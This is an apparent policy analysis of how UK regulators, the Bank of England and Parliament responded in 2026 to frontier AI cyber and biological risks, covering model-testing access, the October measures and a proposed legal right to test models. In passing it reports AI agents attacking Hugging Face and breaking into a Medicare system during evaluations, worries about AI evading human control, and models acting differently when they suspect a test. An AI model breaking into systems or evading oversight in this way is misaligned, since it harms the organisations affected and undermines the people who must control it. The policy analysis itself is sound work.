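Intelligence agencies usually learn about misuse after someone has tried it or begun to plan it. Learning this late works reasonably well for frequent attacks, because the NCSC can study one month's intrusions and warn others before the next. It works badly for biological weapons, because the first successful attempt could be the disaster officials want to prevent.

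The cases that reach MI5 are also a biased sample of terrorists who use AI, because the careless ones are probably easier to catch. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer sends no messages that a company could notice. The absence of known plots is therefore modest reassurance at best, and weakest soon after a release, when few people have had time to work out how to misuse the model.

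Agencies can still use intelligence to set priorities when test results alone are not enough. AISI might find that a model is equally good at helping with two kinds of attack. If a hostile state is preparing for one of them and nobody has shown interest in the other, the government knows which defence to pay for first. Officials can do the same for a model AISI has not seen if they have a rough idea of its abilities from a trend or from similar models.

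Models that act harmfully without being told to are the hardest case. In October 2025 McCallum said that MI5 needed to consider autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said AI might never "mean" to cause harm, but it would be reckless to ignore the possibility (The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025)). The agents that attacked Hugging Face nine months later had no hostile government or criminal group behind them, so MI5 had no plot to uncover and no known enemy to watch. The people running the model were best placed to give a warning.

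## Preparing for any capable model: the Bank of England and the October 2026 measures

Organisations can prepare for a new model before they know what it can do, by assuming that strong attackers will soon have such a model and improving their defences now. The Five Eyes agencies gave company boards this advice in June 2026, and Britain's financial regulators have developed it in more detail. The Bank of England oversees financial stability and supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and in markets.

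### The joint statement of May 2026

Within days of Claude Mythos Preview's announcement in April, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said the issue was how far the model could find weaknesses in other systems that attackers could exploit. Before that was known, he said that cyber risk never goes away and that the best public servants could do was "keep mitigating it", according to City AM's *Bailey warns new AI model could ‘crack’ cyber systems*.

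In May the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA issued a joint statement to financial firms. They wrote that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber security, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They named no model. They asked firms to take action in five areas:

- boards and senior managers should understand the risk and budget for it, including the risk from old systems that suppliers no longer support;
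- technical staff should be able to sort and fix many more software flaws, more quickly;
- firms should know what outside software they depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to repair it;
- firms should limit access to their systems and consider using AI in their defences;
- firms should be able to restore services quickly after a disruption.

The three bodies added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, so a well-run bank should already have been doing most of this. Like the ministers' letter in April, the advice did not depend on AISI's test results. The exception is the suggestion to use AI in defence, which a bank can follow only if it has a suitable model.

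### Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee

Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked the Bank about frontier AI and cyber security on 25 June. Bailey (2026) replied on 9 July with a longer assessment. He wrote that tests had shown that models could plan and carry out cyber attacks by themselves. This mattered for finance because many firms rely on the same suppliers and software, so one flaw could disrupt several firms at once.

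He also listed reasons for caution. Like AISI, he noted that success in a simulation proved little about how models would perform against well-defended targets. The most advanced models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in harder real-world conditions. They could be expensive to use at scale, and only trusted partners had the most powerful versions. But he warned against assuming these limits would last.

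That warning proved wise. Two days after Bailey signed the letter, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a real company. Part of his caution still held, because the agents did not stay hidden for long. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within the week. Cost was already a weak obstacle, as AISI's tests that month showed that open-weight models could run cheaply. A bank that had delayed its spending because of the limits described in the letter would have had little time to reconsider.

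Bailey said the Bank had formed its view from its supervision of firms, its contact with AI providers, and the work of AISI and the NCSC. He did not describe any model tests by the Bank itself. He cited AISI's evaluation for the claim that GPT-5.5 was a step change in cyber skill. The Bank's advice applies to any capable model, but its urgency came partly from tests of particular models. If AISI lost access to models for a long time, the Bank would have to rely more on the developers.

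The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, used three scenarios to deal with the uncertainty. Bailey did not describe them in the letter, but said they reflected three unknowns: how quickly firms improve their defences, whether the models' new skills help attackers more than defenders, and how soon malicious users get frontier models. The level of cyber risk varied between the scenarios, but in each of them, firms might have to assess and repair many more software flaws. Firms could therefore start preparing for that work without knowing which scenario was right.

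Each repair can itself introduce an error or cause an outage, and Bailey thought a much faster flow of updates could threaten the financial system even if nobody attacked it. The Bank was therefore considering whether to expect firms to have stronger means of recovery. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls its systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service while the main one is down.

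### Banks that wanted the models for defence

British banks had trouble getting the strongest models even before the US government's June order. On 29 May Bailey said they still could not use Mythos to check their own systems, six weeks after it first caused concern. CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but that Bailey believed the plan had been caught up in the company's dealings with the US administration.

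Two weeks later the US government suspended foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order added another obstacle for any bank still waiting for Mythos. Any bank that had begun using Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier, lost access for 19 days. The suspension was too short to directly weaken defences much, but it showed banks that they could lose such a tool in one evening. If that happened, their software would still have flaws, and attackers could still use open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

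British regulators gave stronger warnings after the order. On 1 July, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* that officials at the Bank and the FCA were questioning whether existing rules could cope with cyber threats and increasingly autonomous systems.

Bailey did not mention the suspension in his letter to Hillier. He accepted that some restriction on the most powerful models was important for managing the risk, and he encouraged firms to use the "latest accessible" models where appropriate. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves a British bank's defences dependent on which models another government allows it to use. The regulators already expect banks to plan for the failure of an important supplier. A bank that uses one American model to find and repair its flaws should plan for losing access to it too, for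 example by keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute.

In July the Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the forum brings together regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial firms that have access to advanced models. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article from the forum, gives practical advice on harnesses, the software that lets a firm use a model for cyber defence in a controlled way. Firms without access to a model can read this advice but can't follow it until they have one.

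### Calls for international testing

Bailey has also kept asking for better tests. In July he wrote an open letter to the Daily Mail, rejecting its claim that the Bank's own defences were unsophisticated but agreeing that the wider risk was serious. He said the Bank wanted countries to coordinate their testing of frontier models before wider deployment (Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*).

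On 31 August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that could spread across borders. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and asked firms to prepare for several of them failing at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

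A month later Bailey called for rigorous testing of frontier models (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). Six days earlier, Politico had revealed that the White House wanted to review new models before British testers saw them. On 26 November he said countries needed to cooperate on testing before and after release, and that China's involvement was especially important (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

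The emphasis on China makes sense for defenders, because Chinese companies make the open-weight models that AISI has been comparing with frontier models. Early testing would show banks what those open-weight models can do before any criminal can download them. But DeepSeek gave the UK no early access to R1, and Bailey did not explain how China might be persuaded to take part.

### The government's measures of 12 October

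On 12 October the government extended the same approach beyond finance. Narayan told reporters it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's cyber defences, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The main measures are in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

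First, the government will use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Narayan said a central monitoring service had also helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

The government also said it would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords, and to related rules. It wanted to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities better against AI risks, including AI systems that escape human control. It would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

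Finally, the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. This concern is reasonable, since the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the legal measures were tentative, with no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident, she told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). If she is right, the rules would miss the cases where earlier warning would help most. OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for weeks, but the Australian government could not report it because it did not know about it. Carla Baker of the security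 company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting duty will have little effect unless organisations monitor agents in real time.

### The October budget

The government announced new money on 23 October, ahead of the budget on 28 October, as Hürriyet Daily News reports. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the security spending:

- an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing, research and technical standards;
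- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for better monitoring and for medicines and other countermeasures against priority pathogens;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences.

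OpenAI and Anthropic will give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the government's spending on the lab, so the lab's work could depend heavily on two companies whose foreign customers lost access to models earlier in the year.

The table sorts the main measures by how much they depend on access to new models.

| Measure | Helps against an untested model? | Access it needs |
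|---|---|---|
| Faster repairs and better recovery | Yes | None |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Yes, if someone notices them | None |
| Plans for incidents involving AI agents | Yes, though tests would make them more realistic | None |
| AI tools that search for vulnerabilities | Yes | A capable model, though it need not be the newest |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Partly, by detecting threats | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for the work that uses their credits |
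| Extra money for AISI | Only indirectly, through research and tests of other models | The new model itself, for a direct test |

Losing access to the newest American model would hurt some of these measures more than others. The government could still search for flaws using an open-weight model with cyber skills perhaps 4 to 7 months behind. AISI has no such fallback, because its staff cannot test a model by running a different one.

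### How much defence is enough

A defensive measure is worth paying for if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of a damaging attack without the measure, r is the share of that risk it removes, L is the loss from an attack, and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose an attack would cost a bank £50 million and a measure would halve the risk. A £1 million measure is worthwhile if p is above 4%, and the bank does not need to know much about the latest model to judge that. A £10 million measure is worthwhile only if p is above 40%, and the bank needs a much better idea of what attackers can do.

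Installing updates faster is often in the first group, and it helps against every kind of attacker. A stand-in payment system may well be in the second. When officials can't test a model, they can still identify the cheap improvements, but they have trouble deciding when to stop adding more.

The government has cut the time it takes to fix a known flaw from 50 days to eight. The average backlog of known flaws equals the number found per day multiplied by the average days taken to fix each one, so this cut reduces the backlog by 84% if flaws are found at the same rate. If that rate rose by 262%, the increase in Epoch AI's figures for May, the backlog would still be 42% smaller than before. It would return to its old size only if the rate grew more than sixfold.

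But an attacker needs only one useful flaw, and eight days may be too long. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network in just over five hours. This suggests that the right target for repairing flaws depends on how fast models can attack, although it does not mean the government has only five hours to repair each flaw in a real network. In this case, officials learned the model's speed from a test.

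A good defence of the approach is that the Bank's rules, as Bailey explained, already assume that disruption will happen and focus on limiting its effects. A bank can work out how long its customers could manage without payments, then make sure it can restore the service in that time. It needs the same ability after a criminal attack, a faulty update or an accident with an AI agent. In October, for example, an industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, an exercise that would have been useful whatever the cause.

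The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test and is updating CBEST, a scheme for testing firms' security against realistic attackers, according to Business Quarter. Someone still has to choose how severe a rehearsal should be, since preparing for three banks to fail for a day is different from preparing for thirty to fail for a week. The Bank could choose the harder scenario to be safe, but firms would have to pay for the extra protection. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Most therefore accept that they need to do something, but the survey doesn't show how much.

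### Misbehaving agents and biological threats

Stronger defences also offer some protection against a model that misbehaves without an attacker directing it. An agent that breaks into a company from outside must get past the same defences as a criminal, so the same repairs can stop it. Those repairs help much less when a bank runs the agent itself and has given it legitimate access to accounts or software. The bank can limit the agent's permissions and watch what it does. To decide whether those limits are tight enough, it needs to know how often the model tries to get round them, and only tests or experience can show that. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents.

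Biological threats are harder still to prepare for in this way. A company can install a software update overnight, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Better monitoring might detect an outbreak sooner, though only after the pathogen has started to spread. The £65 million for monitoring and countermeasures is a sound investment even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon, because natural outbreaks call for the same monitoring and many of the same medicines. But officials have to choose the priority pathogens in advance, and the head of MI5 has warned that AI might help someone create a new one. To judge how soon that could happen, officials would need biology tests of the newest models, including models they cannot get.

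## The proposal for a legal right to test models

On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a law obliging developers to hand over the models that officials now have to ask for. The committee was called the Business and Trade Committee when it questioned Narayan in July. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a public body and a company disagree about a model's safety.

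### The evidence MPs heard

The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by questioning AISI and senior officials. The report was ready four weeks later.

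Former employees told the hearings that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. People who leave over safety are not typical of a company's staff, but a regulator with the power to demand documents could check the contracts.

The developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. But they apply different safety thresholds, and each company decides whether its own models meet its thresholds. Two companies could therefore make the same promise and release models with very different risks, even if both were honest. MPs also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, that incident reporting is fragmented, and that nobody can reliably recall some models once copies have spread.

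The committee also makes an economic argument. It calculates that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but says people must trust the technology first. The £400 billion figure assumes that AI adds 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the top of a range from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The bottom of the range, 0.4 points, would give about £120 billion. Neither estimate measures how much of the gain depends on safety law. Narayan has also told a parliamentary committee that the UK can benefit from AI only if people adopt it with trust (UK Parliament), so the government and the MPs disagree mainly about how to achieve this.

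### Ten gaps

The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or acceptable risk;
- no statutory power to get access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on training, internal use and containment;
- no required safety evidence before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
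- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- weak rules on liability and redress;
- weak protection for whistleblowers.

The proposal would require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, so that the claims can be verified. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This would have mattered in July, when Fable 5 returned with new safeguards and AISI's results applied only to the old ones.

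Evaluators also need independence from the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel advising California's governor therefore suggested that state officials might assign evaluations, instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. AISI doesn't need the companies' money, but it relies on their goodwill for access to their next model, and a legal right to test models would reduce that pressure.

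The committee also wants developers to complete safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before deploying high-risk systems. Currently, an official who objects to a release has to argue that the model is dangerous, which is difficult without testing it. Under the proposal, the developer would have to provide evidence that the model is safe enough, and missing evidence would count against release.

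Someone would then have to decide what "safe enough" means. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a rule that allowed none would have blocked all of them. A rule could instead set a maximum rate of harmful behaviour, but proving a low rate takes many tests. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a fault occurs in less than a share f of runs. If the runs are independent, the number it needs without a single fault is:

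n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Showing with 95% confidence that a model goes wrong in less than 1% of runs takes 299 runs with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. AISI's cyber challenge in July had 122 runs. If all of them had used one model and none had gone wrong, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.4%. These limits would apply to real use only if the test resembled it and the model behaved the same way when it suspected a test.

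The committee wants a legal duty to report incidents and near misses. The deadline matters. California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the governor's panel wants to cut this to 48 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the break-in during August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That report would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August, and it would have missed a 48-hour deadline whichever day in August OpenAI found out. Neither deadline would have made OpenAI notice the break-in sooner.

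The committee is especially worried about open-weight models, and notes that Chinese developers are producing more of them. It also acknowledges that most of its proposals face a difficulty because companies in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the world's leading models.

### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a new regulator with legal powers to:

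- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

The rules would apply while a company is still developing a system. This is sensible, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a law that applied only after release would not have covered the attack.

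Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee does not want AISI to do all three jobs. If the jobs are separate, engineers may speak more freely to AISI's scientists about a model's weaknesses, because those scientists couldn't ban it. A separate regulator could also investigate AISI's own tests, which caused an incident in July. But the regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and AISI already competes with the companies for them.

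In September, another group of parliamentarians, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a broader regulator, a single body covering all uses of AI. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge of each industry. That objection is weaker against a regulator that deals only with the highest-risk systems. The lawyers also note that developers update AI products continually, so the regulator would often have to decide whether an update was large enough to need a new assessment.

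### The government's position

The government once planned its own law on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes ministers drafting the bill, but it has not appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress under Burnham and says the government rejected a "kill switch" for use in an emergency.

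Ministers argue that cooperation is already working. In a Lords debate in January 2026, the government said that working closely with companies, the national security community and foreign partners had improved the security of AI models (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops a system with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament). His wording would allow an exception for frontier models, but he did not propose one.

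The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to making the committee's case in mid-September. In LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*, he said the UK needs access to models from around the world "to make sure we're protected". He called bodies like AISI the best guardrails. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 two weeks earlier, so the UK already lacked some of the access he said it needed.

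The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee report, which in this case means until mid-January 2027. Burnham set out his own plan on 30 November, 12 days after the committee published its report. The account from 10 Downing Street mentions neither a frontier AI bill nor the report. It includes a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. That could better protect departments, but it would not give AISI access to models for testing.

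### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

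A common standard could cover developers outside the reach of British law, including those in China. It would also prevent a company from escaping the rules by launching in another G20 country first. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which gives governments without their own testing body a reason to join.

*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says that the proposed compact will need American and Chinese approval, and that the US administration resists international regulation. People familiar with the talks described building a coalition of willing countries. They expected private discussions rather than real progress when Burnham took over the presidency in Miami in December.

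American absence has a recent precedent. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the US delegation did not attend the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration. But the US may treat a British summit differently, because the decision stemmed partly from concerns about the host country and the US made AI a focus of its own G20 year.

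Burnham's language about access has also become less definite. At the UN in September he promised standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). Under the November guardrail, experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. A developer might argue that letting experts read its documents, but not run the model, was enough to meet this.

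The Manchester summit is also a year away. If AISI's February estimate of the doubling time holds, the best models will by then be able to complete cyber tasks almost six times as long as those they could complete when Burnham spoke. The committee asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, including cooperation on access to models, and said the talks must not delay safeguards in the UK.

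### Why goodwill may not be enough

Voluntary access is most likely to fail for dangerous models, the ones officials most need to test, because companies may have commercial, legal or political reasons to withhold them. AISI could therefore have access to nearly every model and still miss a dangerous one. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Reuters reported concerns that Britain's cooperative approach might be insufficient (*UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, The Business Times).

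A law could also help a company that wants to cooperate. If every developer has to submit its models, a rival cannot get ahead by skipping the test while the company waits for AISI's results. A company under pressure from another government could reply that British law requires it to share the model.

Some developers now support binding rules. OpenAI has asked for national regulation with independent assessments. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that a rich company can more easily afford expensive tests, so such rules could strengthen OpenAI's position. In November, Amodei published principles for AI legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Developers' support makes it harder to argue that mandatory testing is unworkable, though an American testing law would not by itself give AISI any access.

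A right to test would need to come with a power to act on the results. A law that gave AISI only access to models would not have changed the release of Fable 5, which a peer complained about in June.

### What compulsion could cost

Companies can give AISI help that would be hard to specify in law. A statute can require a company to provide a version of a model without safeguards or details of its classifiers, but it can't make an engineer volunteer that a particular test is likely to underestimate the model. A company that fears a ban may send a lawyer to meet AISI instead of an engineer.

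This is a serious drawback, though Parliament could limit it by keeping the voluntary agreements and reserving the legal power for cases where a developer refuses. Another option comes from Australia, where a parliamentary committee on AI recommended that regulators should not use certain information that companies have to report as grounds for penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently.

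Developers might also launch elsewhere first. If Britain required a month of testing before sale, a company could release the model in the US on schedule and lose only a month of British sales. AISI would then be testing a model that attackers abroad could already use, while British companies waited for it, as the banks did for Mythos. To influence the safeguards before the model was released anywhere, the UK would have to persuade the company to delay its worldwide launch.

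Some critics doubt that any single regulator could do the job. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working in the White House, accepts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that leaving companies alone is unlikely to work. But he thinks AI's risks are too broad for one licensing body, which would also hold too much power and face political pressure from all sides. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. This would spread power more widely, but private auditors face the pressure that Saurous described, and they too need access to the models.

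The US government might object to a foreign regulator demanding an American company's most sensitive product. It could say that each copy increases the risk of theft, or that Britain was imposing a trade barrier. It could also respond by ordering foreign access cut off, as it did in one evening in June. If a British law provoked another such order, AISI could lose the voluntary access it regained in October.

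### Relying less on early access

Another answer is to make AISI less dependent on new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and has much to offer besides pre-deployment testing. The paper notes that access returned 17 days after Politico's report on 24 September. The interruption lasted at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

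Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support British companies that check AI systems for customers. AISI could develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into an industry standard, and help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify companies that meet those requirements. They also suggest research on verifying claims about AI systems, identifying AI agents and tracing the agents' actions.

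This work would continue if Washington cut off access again. It could also help assess a model that AISI cannot test. Evaluators in the US already use Inspect, so an American body could run tasks supplied by AISI on that model, and the results would be easier to compare with AISI's own. Tools for tracing agents would help investigators after an attack, whichever model was involved.

AISI's advice is valuable partly because its staff have worked with models that few other people have seen. AISI has already replaced cyber tests that models completed sooner than expected. Without access to new models, it would take longer to learn that its tests had become too easy, and companies using its standards would rely on those tests too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. The proposal would make a loss of access less damaging, but AISI would still need access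 to do the new work well.

### Would a law have produced Mythos 5.1?

Even if Parliament had passed the committee's bill before September 2026, a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to selected US organisations. A power to prohibit deployment would not have helped either, because Anthropic was not deploying the model in Britain.

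Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. If the law defined a model by its weights instead of its product name, Anthropic would have had to let AISI test those weights before selling Fable 5.1 in Britain. AISI could then have asked for a version with the safeguards off, which would have shown what Mythos 5.1 could do. AISI would still have needed information about how Anthropic vets and monitors Mythos customers.

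How a legal duty to allow testing would have affected Anthropic depends on why it withheld the model, which it has not explained. If it made the decision alone, the duty might have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to comply or give up its British sales of Fable 5.1. If it was responding to a White House request, the law would have given it a reason to refuse that request.

Under a US legal order like the one in June, however, Anthropic would have broken US law by letting AISI's British staff use Mythos 5.1, so it would probably have stopped selling Fable 5.1 in Britain instead. Officials would still have had no test result, and British customers would have lost a useful product.

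To be sure of access in such a case, the UK would need an agreement with Washington that exempts AISI from export restrictions, or at least guarantees it full American test records. Good relations with the US are not enough to secure access. Burnham was due to announce a US-UK defence partnership on AI on 22 September, and two days later Politico reported that the White House wanted to keep new models from British testers.

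### An open-weight release

A British law would have even less effect on a Chinese company that publishes a model for anyone to download. People in Britain could use GLM-5.2 without Z.ai selling it there. The UK could forbid British companies from offering services based on an unassessed model, and careful companies would obey, but criminals and hostile states would still download it.

Conditions on sale would work better against an open-weight developer with a large British business, such as Meta. The regulator could require an assessment before release and threaten penalties that affect the company's other products. The UK could get early access from a developer with no such business only with the developer's consent or through an agreement with its government. Once the weights are public, AISI needs neither and can start testing the same day.

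The table applies the proposal to earlier cases.

| Case | Would a British legal right have helped? | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared after release | Yes, because Google offered the model to the public | A definition of release that includes "experimental" versions |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 during the June suspension | No, because US law barred foreign access | An exemption agreed with Washington |
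| Mythos 5.1 | Perhaps, through the sale of Fable 5.1 | A definition based on weights, and an agreement if the US government objected |
| GLM-5.2 before release | Probably not | Consent from Z.ai, or an agreement with Beijing |
| GLM-5.2 after release | No need for it | Staff and computing power |

A legal right to test models would therefore work best where the developer wants British customers and no other government blocks the testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits these conditions much better than the cases that caused alarm in 2026.

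### The EU's powers

The EU already has a legal right of this kind. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

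The EU's powers apply only to models that companies place on the EU market. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying when documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk, but the Act does not require it to test every model before release.

Mythos 5.1 came out 30 days after these powers took effect. If Anthropic was right that no organisation outside the US had the model, the EU had no more access than the UK, which had no such law. This is weak evidence against such laws, because the Commission may not have asked for the model and Anthropic was not selling it in Europe. ENISA's access to the older Mythos 5 is also weak evidence about the new powers, because ENISA is separate from the AI Office and had negotiated for months.

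Australia may offer the UK a more useful precedent. On 10 November its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules. The parliamentary committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

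A British law could work the same way. Anthropic could satisfy it by letting CAISI run the required tests in the US and send AISI the full records. No British official would need to handle the model. If the UK, the EU and Australia accepted the same tests, a developer would have to give up all three markets to avoid the tests. The US government would still have to let CAISI share the results.
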